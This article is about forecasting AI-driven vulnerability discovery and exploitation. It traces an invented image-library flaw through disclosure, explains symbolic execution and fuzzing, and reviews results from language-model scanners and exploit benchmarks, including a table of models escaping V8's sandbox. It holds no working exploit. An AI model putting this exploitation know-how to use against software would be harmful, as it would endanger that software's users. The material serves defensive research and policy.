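# Forecasting AI vulnerability discovery from the history of automated bug finding and exploitation

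## How a software flaw is found, exploited, reported and fixed

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could use to make the software do what its owner forbids, and vulnerability discovery is the search for such flaws. Programs have done part of this searching for more than twenty years. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update by the AI company Anthropic on its own scanning effort, reports that in 2026 AI models began to find vulnerabilities faster than people can fix them. Defenders look for flaws to repair them and attackers look for flaws to break in, often with the same tools. Nobody has settled which side gains more when the search gets faster, and much of the evidence comes from the history of earlier tools.

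Most bugs have no bearing on security. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) limit the public catalog of vulnerabilities to behavior with a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. An exploit is an input or program that uses a particular vulnerability, and for most vulnerabilities no exploit ever becomes public. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites a study by Householder and colleagues in which 3,164 of 75,807 cataloged vulnerabilities, about 4%, had public exploit code.

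### The life of one flaw

Suppose a volunteer is the maintainer of Larkpix, an invented free library that other programs use to open image files. A maintainer is the person or team responsible for a piece of software. In 2019 the maintainer adds support for an old image format. The new code reads the picture's size from the file, sets aside that much memory, and copies the picture in without checking that it fits. Ordinary files always fit, but if a malformed file contains more picture data than it declares, the surplus spills into neighboring memory. Someone who designed such a file carefully might take control of the program. The maintainer introduced this flaw by accident, but an attacker can also contribute one on purpose when code is being written.

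Larkpix ships, and a phone maker builds it into a messaging app. The flaw is now on millions of phones. It is a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no fix is yet available to users, and it remains one for seven years because nobody has noticed it. (Google's threat analysts use the word more narrowly. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, count only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a patch was public, so a flaw like this one would not appear in their totals.)

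In 2026 a security researcher runs Larkpix on millions of machine-generated image files, and one of them crashes it. To find out whether the crash reveals a vulnerability, the researcher has to reproduce it, trace it to the missing check, and establish that a file from a stranger can reach the faulty code. An attacker who found the same crash would do the same work, then write an exploit and keep the flaw secret. Bilge and Dumitraş, whose results Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarize, searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure. Attackers had used them for 312 days on average, and for as long as 30 months.

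The researcher now has to decide whom to tell. Full disclosure means publishing at once, possibly without warning the maintainer. In direct disclosure, the finder and the maintainer negotiate in private and might not tell anyone else. Coordinated disclosure is a middle course in which the finder tells the maintainer privately, sometimes through an intermediary, and publishes after a fix or a deadline. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes it as today's de facto practice. The Larkpix researcher chooses coordinated disclosure and sends a report on day 0. During the private period, or embargo, an attacker can still find the flaw independently or learn of it from a leak. Where several companies share the affected code, one of them may also commit its fix in public before the others are ready. jericho.blog's *vulnerability embargos are dead* (2026) lists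 this as one of the ways embargoes fail.

The maintainer confirms the report on day 9 and adds a fix to the public source code on day 40. The fix needs testing because a first patch can be incomplete or introduce another vulnerability, as Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, has seen several times. The corrected version of Larkpix comes out on day 47 with a CVE record, an entry in the public catalog that numbers each disclosed vulnerability. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so a forecaster who counts CVE records will miss some of those flaws. Anthropic suspects that it undercounts patches for the flaws it reports for the same reason.

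From day 47 the flaw is an N-day: it is public and has a fix that many users have not installed. The phone maker finishes building the new Larkpix into its app on day 75, and one owner installs the update on day 110. As Willis (2025) of Project Zero points out, the flaw is fixed for that owner only on day 110. By then, an attacker has had 63 days since the fix was released to exploit the flaw on that phone.

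### The 90-day convention

How long a finder should wait before publishing is a matter of custom. In an early example, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that passes reports between finders and software makers, began in October 2000 to publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). Most of the industry later settled on 90 days, largely under Project Zero's influence. Google (2015) extended that deadline to all its researchers, and cited Yahoo's 90-day deadline and the 120-day deadline of ZDI, a program that buys vulnerability reports.

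Before they set deadlines, Project Zero's researchers spent over a decade letting software makers choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Results were much better with a 90-day deadline. By July 2025, 95.5% of the team's reports had led to a fix within the deadline or a 14-day grace period after it. Since the grace period began in 2015, makers had fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (about 85%) within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. Other finders may not get the same treatment, since Project Zero has heard that some companies prioritize its reports over those without a deadline.

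From 2021, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* also gave users time to update. If a vendor released a patch within 90 days, the team published details 30 days after the patch, so the Larkpix details would have appeared on day 77. If attackers were already using a flaw, the vendor had seven days to patch it instead of 90.

The two organizations that have published the most about AI-found flaws both abandoned this timetable in November 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero will publish a flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not a patch is ready. The limit is 90 days at first, 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. Under the 60-day rule, the Larkpix flaw would be published 13 days after the new version and 15 days before the phone update. Under the 30-day rule, it would be published 17 days before users could install any corrected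 version, unless the maintainer worked faster, which the change is meant to encourage. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a limit of 30 days for the more severe flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027.

The two policies differ on whether to delay publishing full technical details after a patch. Anthropic will still withhold them for 30 days. Silvanovich considers such a delay useless, because attackers can now work out the flaw from the patch almost at once, and harmful where it gives users a false sense of secrecy. Silvanovich also declines to sort flaws by severity, because severity doesn't affect the chance that an attacker finds a flaw. That is correct, but a maintainer with too many reports still has to choose which flaws to fix first, and the damage a flaw could do seems a reasonable way to decide.

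### Why each step informs both sides

What the Larkpix researcher learned is equally useful for writing a fix or an exploit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that software for detecting vulnerabilities may also help malicious users find and exploit them. The case for looking for flaws despite this risk rests on two claims that Eric Rescorla set out to test in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*. The first is that it is better for defenders to find a flaw than for attackers to find it, and the second is that finding flaws improves software overall.

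A fix also reveals information about the flaw. Anyone can compare the old version of Larkpix with the new one, see the added check, and infer what happens without it. Project Zero therefore treats a public source code patch as usually equivalent to public disclosure, even when it isn't labeled as a security change. By that standard, the Larkpix flaw became public on day 40, a week before any user could install a corrected version. The maintainer cannot give users the fix without revealing this information.

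CERT/CC models a flaw's life as six events whose order matters: the maker becomes aware, a fix is ready, the fix is deployed, the public becomes aware, an exploit becomes public, and attacks occur. A fix cannot be ready before the maker is aware of the flaw, or deployed before it is ready. The model also assumes that the maker learns of anything the public knows and that a public exploit alerts the public. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* finds that these constraints leave 70 of the 720 possible orders. The best is the order listed above, and the worst begins with attacks. According to CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories*, the whole process of repair has failed when attacks occur before the maker is aware of the flaw.

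CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* then asks how often each outcome would occur if chance alone picked the next event. To get a fix deployed before the public knows, defenders must win three times running: the maker's awareness, the finished fix and the deployment must each come before either of two events that would make the flaw public. Each win has a probability of one third, so all three together have

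1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, or about 0.037.

For a fix to be ready, but not necessarily installed, before the public knows of the flaw, two steps must go in the defenders' favor, which has a probability of 1/9. This baseline assumes equal chances at each step. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that the fix preceded disclosure in 268 of 312 vulnerabilities, or 86%, compared with the 11% expected by chance, so coordinated disclosure evidently has an effect. But if publishing a fix amounts to disclosing the flaw, the fix was the first signal to attackers in those 268 cases, and users' protection then depended on how quickly they installed it. The model covers only the order of events, but the time between them matters just as much.

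### What there is to forecast

The offense-defense balance is how much a change in technology helps attackers relative to defenders. A common argument is that attackers have the easier task because they need only one flaw, while defenders must deal with all of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an October update, counters that an attack usually takes several actions, each of which gives defenders a chance to detect it. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects AI to favor attackers in the near term, with a possible shift toward defenders later if investment and coordination continue.

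The forecasting question is whether attackers or defenders will gain as AI models improve, by how much, and for how long. The answer depends on several quantities that researchers can study separately. The rate of discovery determines how many flaws attackers can race to exploit and defenders can race to fix. Exploitation matters because a flaw harms nobody until someone can turn it into a working attack. Autonomy, meaning how much of the work machines do without human help, determines whether the supply of skilled people still limits the number of attacks. The rate of progress determines how soon measurements of these abilities become outdated.

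Other quantities concern the software and the people who maintain it. If a program's remaining supply of flaws is small, each repair brings defenders noticeably closer to exhausting it, but if the supply is practically endless, repairs hardly reduce what attackers can find. Overlap is the share of one side's vulnerabilities that the other side also finds. It matters because a repair hinders attackers only if they had the flaw or would have found it. Disclosure capacity is how many flaws people can check, report, respond to and fix in a given time, and any flaws found beyond it pile up unrepaired. Patch latency is the time between when a flaw becomes known and when the fix is running on users' machines, and it determines how long attackers have targets. For the owner of the phone, it was 110 days. A forecaster also needs indicators, which are observable measures whose change would show that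 a dangerous capability exists or is near. The National Academies find no widely accepted framework for measuring AI's abilities in this field.

### What the past can tell a forecaster

The simplest forecast extends a past trend. Using a narrow definition of zero-days, Charrier and colleagues counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. These counts were all within the range of 60 to 100 that had held for several years, so a forecaster extending the trend would have predicted a similar number for 2026. But the count includes only exploitation that someone detected and disclosed, so it would fall if attackers became better at hiding.

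Forecasting the race depends most on lags, such as the time from report to patch, but the data on them are poor. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy assembled 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found a disclosure date for 98% of them, evidence of a patch for 15.7%, and the date the flaw was reported to the maker for none. Even the exploitation dates mostly record when a catalog listed the flaw. Averages can also mislead. Householder and colleagues found that the median time until an exploit became public was 2 days, but the mean was 91 because a minority of cases took very long.

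Ratios such as Project Zero's 95.5% seem more reliable because they do not depend directly on how many flaws people find, but they do depend on maintainers having enough time. A team that fixes 19 out of 20 reports on schedule may fix a much smaller share of 200.

Past errors show how much confidence a new forecast deserves. In earlier work, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that a standard statistical method for extending time series was unstable when applied to reported sightings of vulnerabilities, which are sparse and come in bursts. Their later study also had to correct its own data, because one collector had recorded the publication of exploits as actual exploitation. This error accounted for 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement.

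All of this assumes that the process behind the numbers stays roughly the same. For most of the record, skilled people did the work with tools that improved gradually, but a new technique can change the process within months. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it once found a few a year. If "several" and "a few" both mean about three, that is a fiftyfold increase, which could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the earlier years. Anthropic says the old disclosure rules assumed that fixes move at human speed and that two parties seldom find the same flaw independently, and that neither assumption still holds.

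The National Academies expect defenders' work of coordinating teams and deploying patches to be harder to speed up than attackers' work of finding flaws, so historical figures for patch latency may stay usable longer than those for discovery. Under a 90-day embargo, a jump in discovery can also take about three months to appear in public CVE records, which is why Anthropic calls disclosed vulnerabilities a lagging indicator of what its models can do.

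## Automatic discovery: from symbolic execution to language models

The rate of discovery comes first because nobody can exploit or repair a flaw before finding it. In automatic discovery, a program searches other software for flaws and reports candidates without a person directing each step. A good report includes an input that triggers the flaw, like the image file that crashed Larkpix. Exploitation means turning such an input into a working attack, which takes different skills. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, found much clearer evidence of recent gains in exploitation than in discovery, so a forecaster should measure the two separately.

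The fastest automatic method is static analysis, in which a tool scans code for suspicious patterns without running it. Godefroid (2020) explains in the review *Fuzzing* that these tools are prone to false alarms and still miss bugs. Experts who read code by hand can find design errors that no tool catches, but they are scarce and expensive. Symbolic execution and fuzzing avoid most false alarms because they produce an input that makes the program fail.

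### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution analyzes a program with unknowns in place of inputs to work out which inputs reach which code. *Symbolic Execution for Software Testing* (Cadar and Sen, 2013) explains it with a toy program that takes two numbers, x and y. The program first checks whether x is twice y and stops if it isn't. It then fails if x is greater than y + 10. Random pairs of numbers would almost never pass the first check. A symbolic execution tool follows both sides of each branch and records the conditions on x and y that lead to each path.

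| Condition for the path | Example input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x ≠ 2y | x = 0, y = 1 | ends normally |
| x = 2y and x ≤ y + 10 | x = 2, y = 1 | ends normally |
| x = 2y and x > y + 10 | x = 30, y = 15 | fails |

A separate program, called a constraint solver, looks for numbers that satisfy each condition. For the failing path, substituting x = 2y into x > y + 10 gives 2y > y + 10, so y must be greater than 10. The pair x = 30, y = 15 satisfies both conditions, and running the real program on it confirms the failure.

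The toy program has only three paths because the second check runs only when the first succeeds. Where branches are independent, each one doubles the number of paths, so 20 branches give about a million paths and 40 give about a trillion. A loop whose number of repetitions depends on the input can add infinitely many. This path explosion rules out a complete search of any large program. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey, still lists path explosion among the method's limitations.

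Even an incomplete search can find serious bugs. *EXE* (Cadar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2006) reports bugs in the code that filters network traffic on BSD and Linux, in three Linux file systems, and in a widely used library for matching text. Two members of that team then helped rebuild the tool as KLEE. *KLEE* (Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, 2008) reports that the new version found 56 serious bugs across 452 programs containing over 430,000 lines of code. Ten were in Coreutils, the basic command-line programs of many Unix systems, and three of those had been there for more than 15 years.

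KLEE's tests ran over 90% of the lines in the average Coreutils program, and 84.5% of the lines in the whole set. In about 89 hours, KLEE achieved better coverage than the test suite the developers had built up over fifteen years. But these were small programs, and path explosion was already severe. With a memory limit of one gigabyte, KLEE held an average of 51,385 partly explored paths per program at its peak. It found 56 bugs, but in listing their main results, Cadar, Dunbar and Engler call only one of them, in an experimental operating system, a security vulnerability.

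Microsoft's SAGE made the method work on much larger programs, such as Excel, by starting from a valid file. SAGE recorded every condition the program checked as it processed the file, reversed one condition at a time, and used a solver to produce a new file that took the other branch. According to Godefroid, SAGE found roughly a third of the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft typically ran it last, so static analysis and simpler fuzzing had already missed those bugs. The figure is a share of the bugs found, so it doesn't show how many remained. Still, it is good evidence that a new kind of search can find many flaws in code that older tools have already checked.

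### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. In the simplest version, the fuzzer takes a valid file and changes a few bytes at random. Godefroid's sample fuzzer changes at most one byte in a thousand, because the program would immediately reject a heavily altered file. For formats with strict rules, a user can write a grammar that tells the fuzzer what a valid input looks like. This works well, but writing the grammar is laborious, and the results depend on how good it is.

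Random changes rarely satisfy exact conditions. Godefroid gives the example of a program that fails only if an input number plus 3 equals 13. If the number has 32 bits, a random guess has a 1 in 2<sup>32</sup> chance of being right, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. A constraint solver finds the answer, 10, immediately.

AFL, a popular free fuzzer, gets around part of this problem by tracking which branches of the program each input reaches. When an input reaches a new branch, AFL saves it as a starting point for further changes. Suppose Larkpix checks four things about a file before it reaches the faulty code, and a random change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of satisfying each check. Passing all four at once would take about a trillion tries, but a fuzzer that saves its progress after each check needs about 4,000. Testers usually add a runtime checker that reports memory errors even when the program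 doesn't crash.

Google turned this into a permanent service, OSS-Fuzz, which continuously fuzzes open-source software whose security matters to many people. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, report that Google had been fuzzing its own software and open-source projects on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016. By 2020 this had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects. As with KLEE, these totals include bugs of all kinds, only some of which are vulnerabilities. OSS-Fuzz has since grown, and by 2026 its collection included roughly a thousand code repositories.

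### The cost of the next flaw

Maintainers fix the flaws that fuzzers find, so the same machines find fewer new ones over time. Google could add machines, but Böhme and Falk found that this gets expensive very quickly. They ran AFL and a similar fuzzer, LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs, using over four years of processor time. To estimate what more machines would achieve, they rescaled the recorded times, counting six hours on one machine as three hours on two. This assumes that the machines coordinate perfectly, so the estimated costs are, if anything, too low.

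Using 512 machines instead of one cut the time needed to expose a fixed set of known vulnerabilities from 5 hours and 40 minutes to under a minute. Finding additional flaws in the same time required multiplying the number of machines for each further flaw.

Böhme and Falk explain both results by comparing fuzzing to drawing colored balls from an urn and putting each one back. A ball is an input and a color is a flaw. If p<sub>i</sub> is the chance that a random input triggers flaw i, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is

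S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup>].

The term (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup> is the chance that all n inputs miss flaw i. Suppose that a program has five flaws, and that random inputs trigger them with probabilities of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million, 1 in 10 million, 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. The formula then gives these results:

| Inputs tried | Expected flaws found |
|---|---|
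| 1 million | 1.7 |
| 10 million | 2.7 |
| 100 million | 3.7 |

Ten times as many machines find one more flaw, and a hundred times as many find two more. Ten times as many machines also find the easy flaws in a tenth of the time. These diminishing returns depend on the flaws being spread over many levels of difficulty. If all five flaws were equally hard to trigger, the number found would grow in proportion to the number of machines until few were left.

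The result mostly favors a defender who fuzzes first. In an example from the paper, Google no longer finds flaws with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month and finds and fixes five critical flaws. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would then find at most five more in a month.

Individual programs vary a lot, though. On the network analyzer Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On the library libxml2, progress unexpectedly sped up, so Böhme and Falk kept the fuzzer running for three months. They found a second phase of steady growth, so a forecast based only on the first phase would have been too low.

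### Models that read code

A language model can instead read source code, guess where the programmer made a mistake, and run the program to test the guess. Google's Big Sleep, an agent built on a language model, was already reporting flaws in open-source software in 2024. The largest published results come from Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's simple method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The model gets a copy of the program on an isolated machine and a short request to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, runs experiments, and either reports a flaw with evidence or concludes that there isn't one. Many copies of the model work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model rates most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then reviews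 each report and filters out trivial ones.

This search found flaws that had survived decades of testing. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine over the network, but only by combining two mistakes, one of which was normally harmless by itself. Another had been in the video library FFmpeg for 16 years. It was triggered by a video frame divided into thousands of times more pieces than normal, which a fuzzer making small random changes to ordinary videos is very unlikely to produce. Carlini and colleagues note that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it.

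The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. It also produced several dozen other findings, for an average of a few hundred dollars each. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Part of Böhme and Falk's result probably applies here. Repeated runs of one model on one program are also random draws, and the easy flaws keep turning up. Carlini and colleagues spread the runs over different files partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* (2026), by a professional security tester, cites an experiment by the hacker LiveOverflow in which small models, run several times, found the same flaws as large ones. The experiment didn't measure false positives.

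But the exponential cost applies to a fixed tool, and a better model changes the probability of finding each flaw. A flaw that one random input in four billion would trigger may be obvious to a model that reads the line of code containing it. SAGE similarly found more flaws in Windows 7 after simpler fuzzers had finished. It therefore seems likely that extra spending on any one model yields fewer and fewer new flaws, and that each substantially better model can find a new group of them. Researchers could check this by running one model on the same code at many different budgets and counting the distinct, confirmed flaws at each.

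### The Glasswing counts

Project Glasswing gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before similar models spread. Anthropic launched it with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities they rated as high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Access has since widened, and in August Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that a successor model was available in its code-scanning product.

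Anthropic itself also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22 the model had reported 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and as severe as claimed. Applying the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 gives Anthropic's projection of nearly 3,900 real high- or critical-severity flaws.

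That projection assumes the checked reports are typical of the rest. If reviewers took the most convincing reports first, the true rate is lower. The 90.6% figure also does not apply to the other 16,817 candidates, which the model rated medium or low. Even so, one model clearly found thousands of real flaws in a few months. OSS-Fuzz took over three years to find 11,000 open-source bugs, many of which did not affect security.

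Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that it found while testing Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, that is over ten times the number Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the ratio depends on what one counts. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs from Opus 4.6 and that all of them were real. Anthropic's ratio implies at most 27 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148, so most of the 112 bugs must have had no security impact or been counted under other versions.

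### How much of the jump was ability

Epoch AI looked for the effect of Mythos Preview in public vulnerability records from 21 major organizations. High- and critical-severity records were 142% above their 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. A sudden leap in ability could explain this increase, but Epoch AI points out that spending could too. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing, and OpenAI was funding a similar program. Perhaps older models would have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent that much on running them. Public records also lag behind discovery, so part of April's increase may come from flaws that people found before the model's launch, which gives some support to this view.

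Separating ability from spending requires giving two models the same amount of work. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to compare the best models. The closest substitute may be a test that Carlini and colleagues ran on about 7,000 entry points in the OSS-Fuzz collection, with one attempt at each. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595.

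With the same number of attempts, the newer model caused a little over twice as many crashes, while the count of Firefox vulnerabilities rose more than tenfold. The two figures measure different things, since a crash in heavily fuzzed code is a narrow test and many vulnerabilities cause no crash. An attempt with the newer model may also cost more. Still, the gap suggests that a good part of the Firefox increase came from a bigger search.

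Spending more could not have uncovered ten times as many flaws if the earlier model had already searched the code thoroughly and each new flaw cost exponentially more to find, as it does for fuzzers. But if the model had examined only some of the files, a larger budget would have paid for reading the others, and the number of flaws found could have grown almost in proportion to the money spent.

Other evidence suggests a real but limited gain in discovery. XBOW, a company that tests websites for flaws, found Mythos Preview substantially better than earlier models at spotting candidate vulnerabilities, especially with access to source code. But Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in the heavily audited curl library. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at discovery, and that Mythos Preview improves on them mainly by producing fewer false positives and judging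 severity better.

Fort, who founded AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, goes further in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), arguing that the system around a model matters more than the model. He gave eight small or cheap models code containing two flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments companies use to measure usage. Only one fully worked out the other flaw, in OpenBSD.

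A reader then asked whether the models could also recognize when a flaw had been fixed. Fort reran six of them on the corrected FreeBSD function, three times each. Five reported a vulnerability at least once, and three did so every time. A model that flags all code as vulnerable will never miss a flaw, so the perfect score on the original code is much weaker evidence than it first seemed.

Critics objected that the models had been shown where to look. Most of the work in real discovery is finding the faulty function among thousands of others. The essay on Mythos's capabilities points out that the OpenBSD prompt even hinted at the kind of arithmetic that causes the flaw. Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning tools, tested the objection in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) by giving five models the entire file containing each flaw. Each model had eight tries per flaw.

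Only one of the 40 tries ranked the OpenBSD flaw first and explained part of its cause, and two did so for the FreeBSD flaw. The models did much better when Semgrep gave them just the faulty function. The three leading commercial models then recognized the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 tries. The essay's summary is that the models still mostly failed at this easier task, which is too harsh for that FreeBSD result but fair for the OpenBSD flaw, since they seldom explained it completely.

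Semgrep's test confirms that narrowing the search is a large part of the work, but it can't show that older models are unable to find these flaws. A model that succeeds in 10% of tries has about a 43% chance (0.9<sup>8</sup>) of failing eight times in a row, and even Mythos Preview had a thousand runs at OpenBSD.

Fort responded by removing the hints. *System Over Model* (2026) describes a simple scanner that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model. The model summarizes what the file does, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings several times. Given the whole FreeBSD file, six models found the known flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly ignored the repaired version in 17 of 18. Semgrep's much stronger models had mostly failed at the same task with a basic prompt, so the surrounding system clearly helped. However, Fort built the scanner after the flaw became public and tuned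 it for that class of error.

The scanner then checked about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, in ten hours. Hundreds of findings remained after it filtered its results. Reviewers examined the 30 to 40 that ranked highest and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. All of this work, including a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on known flaws, cost less than $100 in model fees, not counting the reviewers' time. Fort acknowledges that the scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE found with its full system, and doesn't claim that the scanner found Anthropic's OpenBSD flaw.

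Outsiders have since reproduced part of this. In *System over model tested*, clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Both seemed to miss the known flaw at first, but a second run found it among many false alarms. Adding a step to check whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code cut the false alarms from 30 to 5 while still flagging the real flaw.

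In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), security engineer Niels Provos reports replicating Anthropic's findings with a purpose-built system and older or open-weight models. Provos also found new zero-days, which are better evidence than any replication because nobody could have tuned the system to find flaws that were still unknown. AISLE makes a similar case from public records, which credit AISLE and Anthropic with three FreeBSD vulnerabilities each in the same release cycle. However, AISLE chose that comparison, and the equal counts don't show how much either company spent.

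Anthropic agrees with its critics that many widely available models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities. But besides the tenfold difference at Firefox, it claims that those models can't find the most sophisticated flaws, or exploit flaws as effectively as Mythos Preview. If so, restricting access to the best model keeps some difficult flaws and the strongest help with exploitation away from attackers for a while, but it doesn't stop them from searching cheaply for simpler flaws. Attackers with weaker models also lack an easy way to tell real findings from false ones. They can be less careful about this than defenders, since they need only a few usable flaws and don't have to send each report to a busy maintainer.

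## Automatic exploitation: turning a known flaw into an attack

Turning a flaw into a working attack has been much harder to automate than finding one. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a crash for 74% of the flaws in CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 historical vulnerabilities. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 520 flaws, most of them from CyberGym, along with an input that triggered each one. It produced a working exploit for 12 of them, or about 2%.

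### Why a crash is not an exploit

The malformed image crashed Larkpix because the surplus data overwrote something the program needed. An attacker who sent that file could shut down the messaging app but could not read anyone's messages. To read them, the attacker would have to keep the program running and make it follow the attacker's instructions. That requires control over what the surplus data overwrites and what it puts there, which many crashes don't allow.

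*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes exploitation as a ladder. An attacker first reaches the faulty code and then triggers the flaw. Next, the attacker turns the flaw into a primitive, a dependable ability such as reading or changing a chosen piece of the program's memory. The attacker then extends this ability to memory that the program's defenses block off, and finally runs their own code.

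Software makers have added protections that make the upper part of the ladder harder to climb, though they don't remove the flaw itself. Address randomization puts a program's code and data in different places in memory each time it starts, so an attacker doesn't know in advance where anything is. A canary is a secret value stored next to important data. An overflow that reaches the data also changes the canary, and the program shuts down when a check finds the wrong value. A sandbox confines risky code, so taking over that code doesn't give an attacker control of the rest of the system.

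Each extra step in an exploit quickly reduces the chance of success. Suppose an exploit takes four steps and its developer has a 50% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the whole exploit succeeds about 6% of the time (0.5<sup>4</sup>). At 80% per step, it succeeds about 41% of the time. A moderate gain in skill at every step can therefore look like a sudden jump in the number of working exploits.

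Few people could do this work, because it requires detailed knowledge of how a specific program uses memory, and that knowledge transfers poorly to other programs. Anthropic thinks that in attacks on already patched flaws, the shortage of experts has limited exploit development more than any other step. Prices also suggest that this expertise is scarce. According to Lee and Brumley, Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a flaw in V8, the Chrome browser's engine for running web-page code, even if the flaw is already public and has a patch.

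### The first exploit generators

The first automatic exploit generators extended symbolic execution by giving the solver a second condition. To produce an exploit, the solver had to find an input that reached the faulty code and also left the attacker in control of what the program did next.

Sean Heelan's 2009 thesis at the University of Oxford, *Automatic Generation of Control Flow Hijacking Exploits for Software Vulnerabilities*, described a system that started from a program and an input that crashed it. The system computed a new input that ran the attacker's code, but it handled only certain kinds of memory overflow. AEG, which Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues presented in 2011, did not need a crash to start from. It took a program's source code, searched for a flaw, and wrote an exploit for it. The same group's Mayhem, from 2012, worked on compiled programs without their source code,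 which is often all that an attacker has. (A later version of Mayhem won a contest between machines in 2016.)

These systems produced real exploits, but under favorable conditions. Wang and colleagues note that earlier generators, including AEG and Mayhem, often relied on strong assumptions. Some handled only one class of flaw or one fixed form of exploit. Others needed certain protections turned off or memory arranged in a predetermined way.

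Those assumptions probably explain why the method did not spread to browsers and operating system kernels for more than a decade. A solver produces one fixed input for one path through the program and one arrangement of memory. Address randomization changes that arrangement each time the program starts, so no fixed input may work. The exploit then has to gather information about its target as it runs and adapt to what it finds. This also makes path explosion worse, since the tool must search through sequences of actions instead of single inputs.

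Some flaws in browser engines are hard to exploit for another reason. An engine like V8 translates web-page code into machine code as it runs, and flaws can arise from how several stages of translation interact. Language models find these hard too. In Lee and Brumley's tests, none of the eight publicly available models gained even a primitive from such a flaw.

### Exploiting a hardened browser engine

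David Brumley, who worked on both AEG and Mayhem, built ExploitBench with Seunghyun Lee to test models against protected software. It consists of 41 flaws in V8. For each flaw, the model received the vulnerable source code, a short description, and the patch, but no input that triggered the flaw. Every protection that normally ships with V8 stayed on. The model had three tries of up to 300 turns each, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one action.

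The test software checked for 16 abilities, from running the faulty line to running code of the model's choice. It rearranged memory between checks, so an exploit that reused addresses from an earlier run or a published article would fail. The following table counts the flaws on which five of the nine models reached each stage in at least one of their three tries.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained a primitive inside the sandbox | Got outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
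|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

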